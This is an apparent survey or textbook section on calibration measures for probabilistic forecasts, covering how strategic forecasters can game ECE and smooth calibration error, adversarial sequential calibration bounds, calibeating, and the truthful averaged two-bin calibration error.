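Interval calibration error is the lowest value, over all choices of bins, of binned ECE plus a penalty for bin width. The penalty stops an evaluator from hiding the coins' error in a wide bin. In the 100-block example, a bin that holds both 1/2 and 0 is at least 1/2 wide and contains 200 of the truthful forecaster's reports, so its penalty is at least 100, far more than the error of 4 that it might hide. Laplace-kernel calibration error is like smooth calibration error but uses a different family of weighting functions. Maximum swap regret and U-calibration error both concern the losses of people who act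 on the forecasts.

The last three rows show how hard it is to have all the properties at once. Proper scoring rules are exactly truthful but, as noted earlier, not complete. Adding √T to the smooth calibration error makes it approximately truthful, though artificially. The truthful forecaster's smooth error is at most a constant times √T, so once √T is added to every forecaster's error, no strategy can do better than truthfulness by more than a constant factor. But a forecaster who correctly predicts every outcome with certainty then receives a score of √T instead of zero, so the measure is not complete. The subsampled score, which Haghtalab and colleagues propose, averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts.

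### Why the ECE gap can grow from √T to T

With identical coins, the truthful forecaster's ECE grows only on the order of √T. Haghtalab and colleagues get a gap of order T by giving each coin a slightly different chance of heads.

Suppose the 100 chances are all different, spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51. Each of the truthful forecaster's coin reports now forms its own group, with an error of about 1/2, and the total ECE rises from about 4 to about 50. In the general construction, the chances can lie anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, so each coin contributes at least 1/4. A third of the forecasts are about coins, so the total is at least T/12.

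The strategic forecaster ignores these differences and reports 1/2 on every coin. The offsetting works as before, because the bias after a report of 1/2 is +1/2 or −1/2 whatever the coin's true chance was. The forecaster's ECE is still zero, and treating the coins as fair adds less than 0.01 to its total Brier loss.

Most of this larger gap comes from the same grouping problem as in the batches. A forecaster who says 1/2 on all the coins and tells the truth about everything else has an ECE of about 4. Merging the reports therefore removes about 46 of the 50 points, and offsetting the errors removes the remaining 4. Smooth calibration error already does most of the merging, so the truthful forecaster's smooth error is about 4.

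Maximum swap regret shares ECE's larger gap because, per forecast, the regret is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. One therefore cannot vanish while the other stays large.

Rounding the reports would prevent the jump to order T. Qiao and Valiant mention that weather services typically round the chance of rain to steps of 5% or 10%. With such rounding, all the coins between 0.49 and 0.51 would get the same forecast. The problem is more serious for systems that report many decimal places. For rounded forecasts, the gain from offsetting is of order √T. In a long record this is small per forecast, but it could still decide a close contest.

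### What the strategy requires

The forecaster must learn about its errors before the known outcomes arrive, but it does not need feedback after every forecast. When all the coin flips come first, it is enough to learn the total number of heads before the known outcomes begin.

The known outcomes must also move the bias in the right direction. If the only certain outcomes are 0s, a forecaster who says 1/2 on the coins can cancel a surplus of heads but not a shortage, so its expected ECE after 100 coins falls only from 4 to 2. A forecaster can overcome this limit by misreporting its beliefs about the coins too. In Haghtalab and colleagues' example for U-calibration error, fair coins are followed only by certain 1s. The forecaster says 5/8 on every coin, which makes a shortage of heads almost inevitable, and keeps saying 5/8 on the certain 1s until the shortage is at most 1. For 100 coins,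 this takes about 31 of the certain 1s and raises the total Brier loss from 25 to about 31.

Nearly certain outcomes work almost as well as known ones. If the later events each have a 90% chance, the forecaster can still offset its bias at 1/2 by forecasting 1/2 for some of them. Its forecasts of 90% for the rest are subject to chance errors, so it can no longer count on a total calibration error of zero.

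Daily weather forecasting comes close to meeting these conditions. In Dawid's description, the forecaster predicts the next day's weather each day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. A place with a long dry season also has many days when it almost certainly won't rain. Elections fit less well because, although many seats are safe, most results arrive on the same night, after the forecaster has made all its forecasts. Qiao and Valiant note that a classifier making all its predictions in one batch cannot use known outcomes to offset past errors at all. The same is true of a language model that answers a fixed set of test questions without learning which answers were right.

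There is little evidence on whether real forecasters do this. Foster and Hart suggest checking whether current errors tend to balance past ones in the records of well-calibrated forecasters, but stress that they are not accusing anyone of doing it consciously. One record they reproduce is evidence against such balancing, though it is weak evidence because it covers a single forecast value. By June 2019, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given about 108,000 forecasts of 10%, and the events happened 9% of the time. A forecaster trying to balance its record would have had many chances to reduce that shortfall of roughly 1,000 events. Foster and Hart also mention that forecasters may hold back because they are judged on their Brier scores too.

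## Nudging forecasts of fair coin flips

A forecaster can lower its smooth calibration error and its distance from calibration even when it knows no outcome in advance. Qiao and Zheng (2024) showed this in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* for fair coin flips, where the honest forecast is always 1/2. Their forecaster sometimes says slightly more or less than 1/2, depending on the earlier flips. Heads count as 1 and tails as 0, and errors are totals over T flips.

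The honest forecaster's expected error grows like √T, where T is the number of flips, and is about 40 after 10,000 flips. This is true for ECE, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration. Qiao and Zheng found a strategy whose smooth calibration error and distance from calibration grow no faster than (log T)^(3/2), even though nobody can predict a fair coin.

### A fixed nudge

The simpler of the two strategies tracks a gap, the sum of the outcomes so far minus the sum of the reports. The forecaster reports 1/2 + ε when the gap is positive, 1/2 − ε when it is negative, and 1/2 when it is zero. A report of 1/2 + ε is ε higher than the true chance, so it lowers the gap by ε on average. The coin flips move the gap up or down at random, while the nudges pull it back towards zero.

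To see what this does to the smooth calibration error, Qiao and Zheng split the error into two parts:

smCE ≤ |final gap| + Σᵥ |v − 1/2| · |bias(v)|

If the weighting function gave every report the same weight, only the first part would matter. The second part is needed because the weights at v and 1/2 can differ by up to |v − 1/2|. When a forecaster reports 1/2 + ε on n fair flips, the bias at that report is about −nε, so these flips add about nε² to the bound.

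A larger nudge keeps the gap smaller, on the order of 1/ε, but increases the second part, which is about Tε² over the whole sequence. Qiao and Zheng set ε to T^(−1/3), which makes both parts of order T^(1/3). This ignores constant factors, and for 10,000 flips a nudge smaller than their 0.046 works better. With ε = 0.02, the final gap averages about 6 and the second part is about 4, so the smooth error is about 10 instead of 40.

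### Waiting before nudging

The fixed nudge keeps the gap small throughout, although the measure depends only on the finished record. The full strategy puts off nudging and does much less of it. With L flips left, the forecaster goes through this cycle:

1. It says 1/2 for the next L/2 flips.
2. It compares the number of heads in those flips with the expected number, L/4. The difference is the surplus of heads or tails.
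3. It shifts its report by √(ln L / L), upwards after a surplus of heads and downwards after a surplus of tails.
4. It repeats the shifted report until the sum of its reports in this cycle is within 1 of the sum of the outcomes.
5. It starts again with the flips that remain.

For T = 10,000, the first 5,000 flips typically leave a surplus of about 28. If there were 2,528 heads, the forecaster shifts its forecast by √(9.21/10,000), or about 0.03, and starts saying 0.53. Each report reduces the surplus by about 0.03 on average, so removing the whole surplus takes roughly 930 flips. The number can easily be 500 higher or lower, but 5,000 flips are available. The forecaster then has about 4,070 flips left and begins a second cycle, in which the typical surplus is 18 and the shift is 0.045.

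These figures follow Qiao and Zheng's informal description. Their exact rule adds twice the surplus divided by L to the shift, which makes the first shift about 0.036 and closes the gap in about 780 flips. With this addition, even a large surplus will probably disappear before the flips run out. The probability of failure in a cycle is of order 1/L.

The surplus is of order √L, so multiplying it by the shift gives an error of order √(log L) per cycle. Each cycle uses at least half of the remaining flips, so there are only about log T cycles. Their smooth errors add up to at most order (log T)^(3/2).

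Approximate smooth calibration errors for two sequence lengths are:

| Strategy | 10,000 flips | 1,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 1/2 | 40 | 400 |
| Fixed nudge of a well-chosen size | 10 | 47 |
| Full strategy | 5 to 13 | 10 to 23 |

The ranges in the last row allow for a leftover gap of up to 1 in each cycle. The full strategy has no clear advantage over a good fixed nudge at 10,000 flips, but it does at a million. The full strategy also requires the forecaster to know when the evaluation will end. If the evaluation stopped unexpectedly after 5,000 flips, a forecaster using the full strategy would have the same error as an honest one, while the fixed nudge would already have reduced the gap.

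### Why smoothing makes this possible

Suppose the forecaster says 0.5 on the first 5,000 flips, of which 2,528 land heads, and 0.53 on the next 900, of which 449 land heads. The bias at 0.5 is 2,528 − 2,500 = +28, and the bias at 0.53 is 449 − 477 = −28. The table compares this record with an honest forecaster's record on the same 5,900 flips.

| | Always says 0.5 | Switches to 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
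| ECE | 27 | 56 |
| Smooth calibration error | 27 | 0.84 |
| Distance from calibration | 27 | at most 1.68 |
| Total Brier loss | 1,475 | 1,475.87 |

ECE adds the sizes of the two biases, so the nudge roughly doubles the error. In the smooth calibration error, the weights on the two reports can differ by only 0.03, so the biases cancel except for 0.03 × 28 = 0.84.

The distance is small because slightly changing a few reports would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Suppose 28 of the flips that landed heads after a report of 0.5 had been given 0.53 instead, and 28 of the flips that landed tails after a report of 0.53 had been given 0.5. The forecaster would then have said 0.5 on 5,000 flips, with 2,500 heads (50%), and 0.53 on 900 flips, with 477 heads (53%). This changes 56 reports by 0.03 each, for a total of 1.68.

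Qiao and Zheng prove more generally that the distance from calibration is at most a constant times the sum of the smooth error and the number of different reports. Their strategy uses about log T different reports, so the distance also grows no faster than (log T)^(3/2).

The nudging strategy fails under plain ECE, and no other strategy does much better. Ji and Gu point out that independent fair flips are enough to force an ECE of order √T on every forecaster. The property that stops smooth calibration error from overreacting to tiny changes in the forecasts also lets the forecaster use one report to offset the errors of another.

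Requiring round numbers does not prevent nudging either. A forecaster limited to multiples of 10% could offset a surplus of 28 heads by forecasting 60% for about 280 flips. The smooth error for that cycle would be about 2.8, still far below the honest forecaster's.

The false reports are also hard to detect from the outcomes alone. An evaluator who checked only the 900 reports of 0.53 would find 28 fewer heads than forecast. That shortfall is less than two standard deviations, so it could easily be due to chance.

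### The cost in Brier loss

The Brier score does penalize the shift, by an expected ε² per flip. The first cycle's 930 shifted reports add about 930 × 0.0303², or 0.86, to a total expected loss of about 2,500. Later cycles have larger shifts on fewer flips, and each adds slightly less than the first. Over the whole sequence, the extra expected loss is about 5, or 0.2% of the total.

This penalty is too small to deter nudging if the evaluator adds the Brier loss to the smooth calibration error. The honest forecaster's combined score is about 2,540, while the nudging forecaster's is below 2,520.

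Giving the Brier loss more weight discourages large shifts but not very small ones. Suppose a forecaster says 1/2 for the first 5,000 flips, then 0.501 for the rest if heads are ahead and 0.499 if tails are ahead. Its expected smooth error falls from about 40 to under 38, while its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.005. The cost is proportional to ε², but the reduction in the expected gap is proportional to ε itself. Whatever fixed weight the evaluator gives the Brier loss, a small enough shift still pays. (Gokul and colleagues obtain a nearly truthful measure by first subtracting an allowance for chance error from the smooth error, and then adding a small Brier term.)

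The same arithmetic limits how far a forecaster can nudge its forecasts and still have a low smooth error. Qiao and Zheng show that on fair flips the expected smooth error is at least the expected sum of the squared shifts, which equals the expected extra Brier loss. They prove it with the weighting function f(u) = 1/2 − u, which makes the expected weighted error positive whenever the forecast differs from 1/2. So if a forecaster's expected smooth error is 10, nudging added at most 10 to its expected Brier loss. Ji and Gu describe this penalty as mild, and construct an adversary that makes the penalty large by changing the coin's bias in response to the gap.

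### Other independent events

Qiao and Zheng proposed distance from calibration as a measure for sequential forecasts, and they acknowledge that it may give forecasters a reason to depart from the right predictions. The problem is not peculiar to fair coins. Haghtalab and colleagues extended the strategy to any sequence of independent events whose probabilities the forecaster knows. The strategic forecaster's smooth error and distance are again at most of order (log T)^(3/2). If the probabilities all stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, the truthful forecaster's are at least of order √T. (When nearly every event is close to certain, honest forecasts have little chance error, so there is less to gain.)

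This result is stronger in one respect than the earlier example with blocks of three outcomes, which needed a special sequence. The gap here appears on every sequence of this kind, although the error does not quite reach zero.

In the extended strategy, the forecaster compares the average probability in the first half of the remaining events with the average over all of them. If the two are close, it proceeds much as it does with coins, reporting the first half's average and then the second half's average, shifted to offset the surplus.

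If the first-half and overall averages are far apart, the forecaster does not need to shift its report. Suppose 5,000 events each have a 30% chance and the next 5,000 each have a 70% chance. The forecaster reports 40% from the start, the midpoint between the first half's average of 30% and the overall average of 50%. After 5,000 events, about 1,500 have happened against a forecast of 2,000, so the gap is about −500. Each later event raises the gap by 0.3 on average, so after about 1,670 more reports of 40% the gap is back near zero. The forecaster has used only one number up to that point, so its smooth error is at most 1.

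The forecaster has also reported 40% about 6,670 times without ever believing it. These reports are 0.1 too high in the first half and 0.3 too low afterwards, which adds about 200 to an honest Brier loss of about 1,400. That is much more than the 0.86 added by nudging coin forecasts, and adding the Brier loss to the smooth error would deter this misreporting. But the forecaster can add less Brier loss on this sequence by treating each half as a separate run of identical coins and nudging its reports slightly around 30% and then around 70%. The errors of the two halves add up to at most a small multiple of (log T)^(3/2), and the extra Brier loss is again only a few points.

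## Forecasting against an adversary without any knowledge

The forecasters discussed so far knew the true chances and misreported them. A forecaster who knows nothing can also get a low calibration error, even against an adversary who picks every outcome to make the forecasts look bad. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and the record so far. On each occasion, the forecaster picks a report and the adversary picks an outcome of 0 or 1, and neither sees the other's current choice. Calibration errors and regret are totals over T forecasts unless marked as per forecast, and Brier scores are averages.

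### Why a predictable forecaster fails

If the forecaster's method is deterministic, the past record fixes the next report, so the adversary can work it out in advance. The adversary then picks outcome 1 when the report is below 1/2 and outcome 0 otherwise. For example, it makes it rain after a forecast of 30% and keeps it dry after a forecast of 60%. Every report misses by at least 1/2, and all the misses at any one value go in the same direction, so they don't cancel and the ECE is at least T/2. Ji and Gu credit Oakes and Dawid, both writing in 1985, with showing that no deterministic forecaster can guarantee an ECE that grows more slowly than T.

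The adversary succeeds only because ECE counts errors at nearby reports separately. If a forecaster alternates between 49% and 51%, the adversary makes it rain after every 49% and keeps it dry after every 51%. These errors almost cancel in the smooth calibration error.

### Randomising between neighbouring values

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can draw its reports at random in a way that makes its expected ECE per forecast go to zero as the number of forecasts grows, whatever the adversary does. The adversary may know the probabilities of the draw, but it has to choose the outcome before seeing which report is drawn.

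Foster and Hart call a particularly simple method of this kind forecast hedging. The forecaster reports only values on a grid, such as the multiples of 10%, and keeps track of the bias at each one. A report of 0% can never be too high and a report of 100% can never be too low, so the bias is positive or zero at the bottom of the grid and negative or zero at the top. If some value has a bias of exactly zero, the forecaster reports it. Otherwise the bias must change from positive to negative between two neighbouring values, and the forecaster chooses between them at random.

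Suppose these are the two neighbours:

| Report | Times used | Wet days | Wet days expected | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 11 | 8 | +3 |
| 50% | 12 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the biases. This leaves the adversary little room to raise the sum of the squared biases over the whole grid. If the forecaster were certain to say 40%, the adversary would make it rain, which would raise the bias from 3 to 3.6 and the sum by 3.96. If the forecaster were certain to say 50%, the adversary would keep the day dry and raise the sum by 1.25. With the random draw, the expected rise is only 0.43 if it rains and 0.38 if it does not.

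A slightly different version sets the probabilities from the average bias at each value rather than the total bias. Foster and Hart prove that its expected ECE per forecast is, in the long run, at most half the distance between grid points, which is 0.05 for multiples of 10%. No method can guarantee a lower ECE on that grid, because if each day independently has a 5% chance of rain, every available report is off by at least 0.05.

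### How low the ECE can go

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the forecasts over more values, each with its own random error. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the best compromise with an argument due to Hart. Suppose the adversary has to announce the chance of rain before each forecast. The forecaster can then round this chance to one of m grid values, which adds an error of at most T/m over T forecasts. If it uses all the values equally often, each has a random error of about √(T/m), for a total of about √(mT). With a million forecasts and 100 grid values, the rounding and random errors are both about 10,000. In general, the best m is about T^(1/3), which makes the total error of order T^(2/3). By the minimax theorem of game theory, a forecaster who randomises can do equally well even if the adversary doesn't announce the chance.

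*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) improved this rate, which had stood for more than two decades. In the imagined game with announcements, the paper's forecaster gets a lower calibration error than honest rounding by misreporting the chances it hears. Suppose its earlier reports of 60% were too low and the adversary now announces a 50% chance. Another report of 60% will be too high on average, so it cancels part of the earlier error.

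Dagan and colleagues study this cancellation through a game on a row of cells. The first player points to an empty cell. The second player erases any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus stands for reports that were too low. The second player can erase it when the first points to a cell on its left, just as the forecaster can cancel the error at 60% when the true chance is lower. The signs left at the end represent errors that the forecaster failed to cancel. Dagan and colleagues proved that the second player can erase enough signs to bring the exponent below 2/3, but they did not say how far below.

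In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained an explicit exponent by finding a better strategy for placing the signs. Their forecaster's expected ECE is of order T^0.6629, which lowers the exponent by less than 0.004. The proof uses the minimax theorem, so it shows that such a forecaster exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute its reports. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, describes an algorithm that beats the old rate by an unspecified amount and whose number of steps grows roughly like T^3.5.

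In the other direction, Dagan and colleagues built an adversary that, without seeing any of the reports, forces an expected ECE of order T^0.54389 on every forecaster. This is slightly more than the T^0.528 that Qiao and Valiant obtained by sidestepping. The true rate lies between Dagan and colleagues' lower bound and the upper bound. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, this puts the expected ECE between about 1,800 and 9,500.

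An evaluator can remove the benefit of misreporting by grouping the reports. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* considers sequences in which the forecaster and the evaluator both see the true chance of each event. The evaluator computes a separate ECE for reports well above the true chance, well below it, and close to it. Misreporting often enough to cancel errors produces a large ECE in the high or low group, while honest reporting leaves the errors from random outcomes in the close group. Every forecaster therefore has an ECE of order at least T^(2/3) in at least one group.

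### Distance from calibration without randomising

A forecaster can keep its distance from calibration small against the adversary without any random draws. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) starts from an imaginary forecaster who can choose a forecast after seeing the outcome. On a grid with spacing 1/m, this forecaster finds two neighbouring values as in forecast hedging, with a positive or zero bias at the lower one and a negative or zero bias at the upper one. It picks the upper value after a wet day and the lower value after a dry day. Each new error therefore has the opposite sign to any existing bias at that value, and since an error is at most 1 in size, no bias ever exceeds 1 in size. The grid has m + 1 values, so the ECE is at most m + 1.

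A real forecaster has to report before seeing the outcome, but it can track the imaginary forecaster's record and report either of the two neighbours. Its reports differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/m each, or T/m in total. The imaginary forecaster's ECE is at most m + 1, and distance from calibration is never larger than ECE, so the real forecaster's distance is at most T/m + m + 1. Setting m to √T gives 2√T + 1. For 10,000 forecasts, the forecaster reports multiples of 1% and its distance is at most 201, or about 0.02 per forecast.

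The adversary can predict each of these reports but gains nothing from doing so, because the neighbouring values are so close together. Foster and Hart point out that when a deterministic method has a guarantee for a smoothed measure, the guarantee holds even if the forecaster publishes each forecast before the outcome and people react to it. A forecaster who randomises to keep its ECE low loses its guarantee if the adversary sees the result of the draw before choosing the outcome.

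### An adversary that makes corrections costly

Fair coin flips cannot show that √T is the best possible rate, because the nudging strategy does far better on them. Qiao and Zheng therefore let their adversary stop the flips at a bad moment for the forecaster and repeat one outcome from then on, but this forced a distance of only order T^(1/3). Ji and Gu closed the gap between T^(1/3) and √T in November 2026, with a proof based partly on ideas from the language model GPT-6 Astra.

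Their adversary keeps track of S, the sum of the outcomes so far minus the sum of the reports. It makes the chance of a 1 on the next occasion

q = 1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3

For 10,000 forecasts, r is about 33, so each unit of S shifts the chance of a 1 by 0.0075. If S is +20, that chance is 0.65. To lower S, a forecaster must report more than 0.65, which is further from 1/2 than the same correction would require with a fair coin.

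The weighting function f(u) = 1/2 − u reflects this extra distance. A report of p contributes (1/2 − p)(q − p) to the weighted error on average, where q is the true chance. On a fair coin, reporting 0.01 above the true chance contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. When the chance is 0.65, the same correction contributes 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0016, sixteen times as much. On a fair coin the contribution is the square of the correction, so small corrections add very little. When the chance is 0.65, the contribution also includes a term proportional to the correction.

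If the forecaster makes no corrections, S drifts at random and may reach r or −r. The adversary then stops randomising and repeats one outcome until the end, choosing 1 if S is positive and 0 if S is negative. Every report lies between 0 and 1, so S can't move back towards 0, and the smooth calibration error is at least r.

The proof adds up the two effects. Let A be the total weighted error under f. While the adversary is still randomising,

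E[A] = E Σ [(q − p)² − S(q − p)/(4r)]

E[S²] = E Σ [q(1 − q) + (q − p)² + 2S(q − p)]

where S inside the sums is its value just before each forecast. To keep S small, the forecaster has to make S(q − p) negative, but that raises A. Adding 1/(8r) times the second equation to the first cancels this product and leaves

E[A] + E[S²]/(8r) ≥ (1/(8r)) E Σ q(1 − q)

The chance q stays between 1/4 and 3/4 during this phase, so every term on the right is at least 3/16. If the phase lasts for all 10,000 forecasts, the right-hand side is at least 7, so the forecaster can't keep both S and A small. Ji and Gu account for the phase possibly ending early and obtain an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155, and a distance of at least half that.

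| Measure | A forecaster can guarantee at most | An adversary can force at least | The two bounds for a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | order T^0.6629 | order T^0.5439 | 9,500 and 1,800, ignoring constants |
| Smooth calibration error | 4√T + 2 | 9√T/155 | 4,002 and 58 |
| Distance from calibration | 2√T + 1 | 9√T/310 | 2,001 and 29 |

The guarantee for distance implies one for smooth calibration error, which is at most twice the distance. The growth rate of both measures is now known, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about 70.

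### What a proper score guarantees

Take the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with rain on every second day. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern and one who says 50% every day are both perfectly calibrated, as Foster and Hart point out, but their Brier scores are very different. A timid forecaster, who also knows the pattern but never goes beyond 25% or 75%, has the worst calibration of the three:

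| Reports | ECE per forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% before dry days, 100% before wet days | 0 | 0 |
| 25% before dry days, 75% before wet days | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

A forecaster facing an adversary can guarantee low regret, which *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) defines as the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single report, chosen in hindsight and repeated throughout. The forecaster cannot guarantee a low Brier score, because every method scores at least 0.25 on average on fair coin flips.

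A forecaster can achieve low regret under the Brier score without any knowledge or randomising by reporting the frequency of rain so far. By a bound in Foster and Hart's work, its total regret over T forecasts is at most ln T + 1, or about 10 for 10,000 forecasts. If it rains on 10% of those days, the best constant report has an average score of 0.09 and this forecaster averages at most about 0.091, whatever the order of the wet days.

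Low regret guarantees only that a forecaster scores nearly as well as the best constant report. On the alternating sequence the best constant report is 50%, so the running frequency also scores about 0.25 and never picks up the pattern. Low regret also doesn't imply calibration. The timid forecaster has a far lower Brier score than any constant report, yet each of its reports is off by 25 percentage points. Because the running frequency is a deterministic forecast, an adversary can raise its ECE to T/2 while its regret stays below ln T + 1.

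The converse does hold. The refinement part of the Brier score never exceeds the score of the best constant report, so a forecaster whose calibration part is close to zero must have a regret per forecast that is close to zero or negative.

### Calibeating another forecaster

A forecaster without knowledge of its own can still improve on an expert's forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg's relabelling removes the calibration part of the expert's Brier score, but only in hindsight. Foster and Hart's procedure removes it while the forecasts are still arriving. When the expert says 70%, the procedure reports how often it has rained on the earlier days when the expert said 70%. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" because it beats the expert's Brier score by the calibration part.

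If the expert uses k different reports, the new Brier score after T forecasts is at most the refinement part of the expert's score plus k(ln T + 1)/T. For an expert who uses the eleven multiples of 10%, the extra term after 10,000 forecasts is about 0.011. On the alternating sequence, the procedure soon replaces the timid forecaster's 25% with 0% and 75% with 100%, and the Brier score falls from 0.0625 to nearly zero. The procedure depends only on which days received the same report, so it would work equally well if the expert called days "red" or "blue" instead of giving numbers.

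The expert has to repeat its reports often enough for the past frequencies to be informative. Suppose it uses each report on exactly two days, the first dry and the second wet. The refinement part is 0.25, but the procedure reports 0% for every wet day and scores at least 0.5.

*Calibeating Made Simple* describes the procedure more generally, as running a separate low-regret forecaster for each value the expert reports. This works for any proper scoring rule that has a low-regret method. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives a single algorithm whose regret grows only like log T under the Brier score, the logarithmic rule and every rule that changes gradually with the report.

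The simple procedure is deterministic, so an adversary can make the procedure's reports badly calibrated. Foster and Hart also construct a randomised version that both calibeats the expert and is calibrated. Doing both requires a somewhat longer record than calibration alone. According to *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026), reducing the ECE per forecast to ε while keeping the Brier score within ε² of the expert's takes on the order of 1/ε³ forecasts, and no method can do it with fewer. When ε is 0.01, that is about a million forecasts.

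### Do these guarantees depend on the Brier score?

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, ask whether calibration and calibeating carry over from the Brier score to other proper rules. Calibration carries over to all bounded proper rules at once, because the calibration part under any such rule is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier score's calibration part, and so goes to zero whenever the Brier part does. The logarithmic rule is not bounded, since rain after a reported 0% chance gives an infinite loss.

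Calibeating does not carry over, because two rules can disagree about which way of sorting the days is better. Foster and Hart use the spherical rule as a counterexample. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, divides it by √(r² + (1 − r)²), and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose it rains on 15 of 60 days and two forecasters give these reports:

| Forecaster | Reports | Brier score | Spherical score |
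|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% on 6 days, all wet; 1/6 on 54 days, 9 of them wet | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Rival | 0% on 30 days, all dry; 50% on 30 days, 15 of them wet | 0.125 | 0.146 |

The expert and the rival are both perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier score, the rival matches the refinement part of the expert's score, which is all calibeating requires, but under the spherical rule it does worse than the expert.

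Foster and Hart address this by sorting the days by both forecasters' reports together. In the example, the days when the expert says 1/6 would be split into one group where the rival says 50% and another where the rival says 0%. A forecaster whose Brier score matches the refinement part of this combined sorting is calibrated and calibeats the expert under every bounded proper rule.

### What a good calibration record proves about knowledge

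Since a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test on any sequence, passing one is not evidence of knowledge. Under unbinned ECE, such a forecaster can even score better than a truthful expert. The truthful forecaster in the earlier batch example, whose reports were all different, never had an error below 1/3 per forecast. On the same events, a forecaster who knows nothing and hedges on the multiples of 10% can expect an error of at most 0.05 in the long run. An expert paid only on ECE would do better to ignore its knowledge and hedge.

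A good calibration record shows that, on average, users could have taken the reports at face value, which is useful in practice. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the buyers stopped adjusting the forecasts.

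A forecaster's score is evidence of knowledge only if it beats what an ignorant forecaster could have scored on the same events. In the 60-day example, always reporting the overall frequency of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The expert and the rival both score 0.125, which they could do only by telling some of the wet days from the dry ones. But failing to beat the ignorant forecaster does not prove ignorance. On fair coin flips, someone who knows the exact chances does no better than someone who says 50% out of ignorance.

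## A truthful calibration score for a fixed batch of forecasts

For batches of independent outcomes, Hartline and colleagues constructed a complete and sound calibration measure that is also exactly truthful, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). A forecaster cannot lower its expected ATB by misreporting its beliefs, even by reporting their average. No measure with all three properties exists for sequences. Errors below are averages per forecast.

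### Cutting the scale at a random point

ATB puts the forecasts into two bins, one on each side of a cut q. In each bin it adds up the errors with their signs and squares the sum. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages the result over all positions of the cut between 0 and 1:

ATB = average over q of (1/T²) [ (Σ yₜ − rₜ over reports below q)² + (Σ yₜ − rₜ over the other reports)² ]

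Computing this doesn't require drawing a random number, because the sums change only when the cut passes a report. Suppose a forecaster gives chances of rain of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for four days, and only the first day stays dry. The errors are −0.1, +0.7, +0.4 and +0.2.

| Position of the cut | Width | Sum below the cut | Sum above the cut | Squares added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
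| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 |

Weighting the last column by the widths gives 1.196, and dividing by 4² gives an ATB of 0.075. If the four reports were the true chances of rain, the expected ATB would be 0.044.

### Why no report can beat the truth

The proof uses one fact about independent outcomes, which is that the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Let pₜ be the true chance of event t, and consider any bin B. The expected square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

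E[(Σ yₜ − rₜ over B)²] = (Σ pₜ − rₜ over B)² + Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) over B

The last sum is the chance error. The forecaster's reports decide which events go into which bin, but every event ends up in exactly one of them, so the chance errors of the two bins always add up to the same total. Averaging over the cuts gives

expected ATB = ATB computed with p in place of y + (1/T²) Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)

No report affects the second term. The first is never negative, and it is zero when every report equals the true chance.

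Other reports can also make the first term zero. Take two events with chances of 25% and 75%, for which misreporting lowered the expected smooth calibration error from 0.234 to 0.188. Hartline and colleagues work out ATB for each possible pair of outcomes:

| Outcomes | Probability | ATB for 25% and 75% | ATB for 50% twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.25 |
| Both happen | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.25 |
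| Only the second happens | 9/16 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Only the first happens | 1/16 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected score | | 0.09375 | 0.09375 |

Under the older measures, averaging the reports never raised the error. Under ATB, averaging raises the error when both events turn out the same way, and the expected gains and losses cancel exactly. The forecaster therefore expects the same error whether it reports the average or its true beliefs, as long as it knows the exact average of the true chances in the batch.

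The argument depends on the squaring. Taking the square root of ATB to return to a more familiar scale would bring back the incentive to misreport. In the two-event example, the expected square root is 0.263 for the truthful forecaster but 0.188 for the one who says 50% twice.

### The weight that breaks squared binned ECE

The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each bin's squared sum by T times the number of forecasts in the bin, instead of by T². The total chance error then depends on how the reports group the questions, so reporting the average lowers this error too.

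In the earlier example of 50 questions with a 0.6 chance and 50 with a 0.8 chance, the variances of the two groups are 12 and 8:

| | Truthful reports, two bins | Constant 0.7, one bin |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by T × bin size | 12/5,000 + 8/5,000 = 0.004 | 20/10,000 = 0.002 |
| Dividing by T² | 12/10,000 + 8/10,000 = 0.002 | 20/10,000 = 0.002 |

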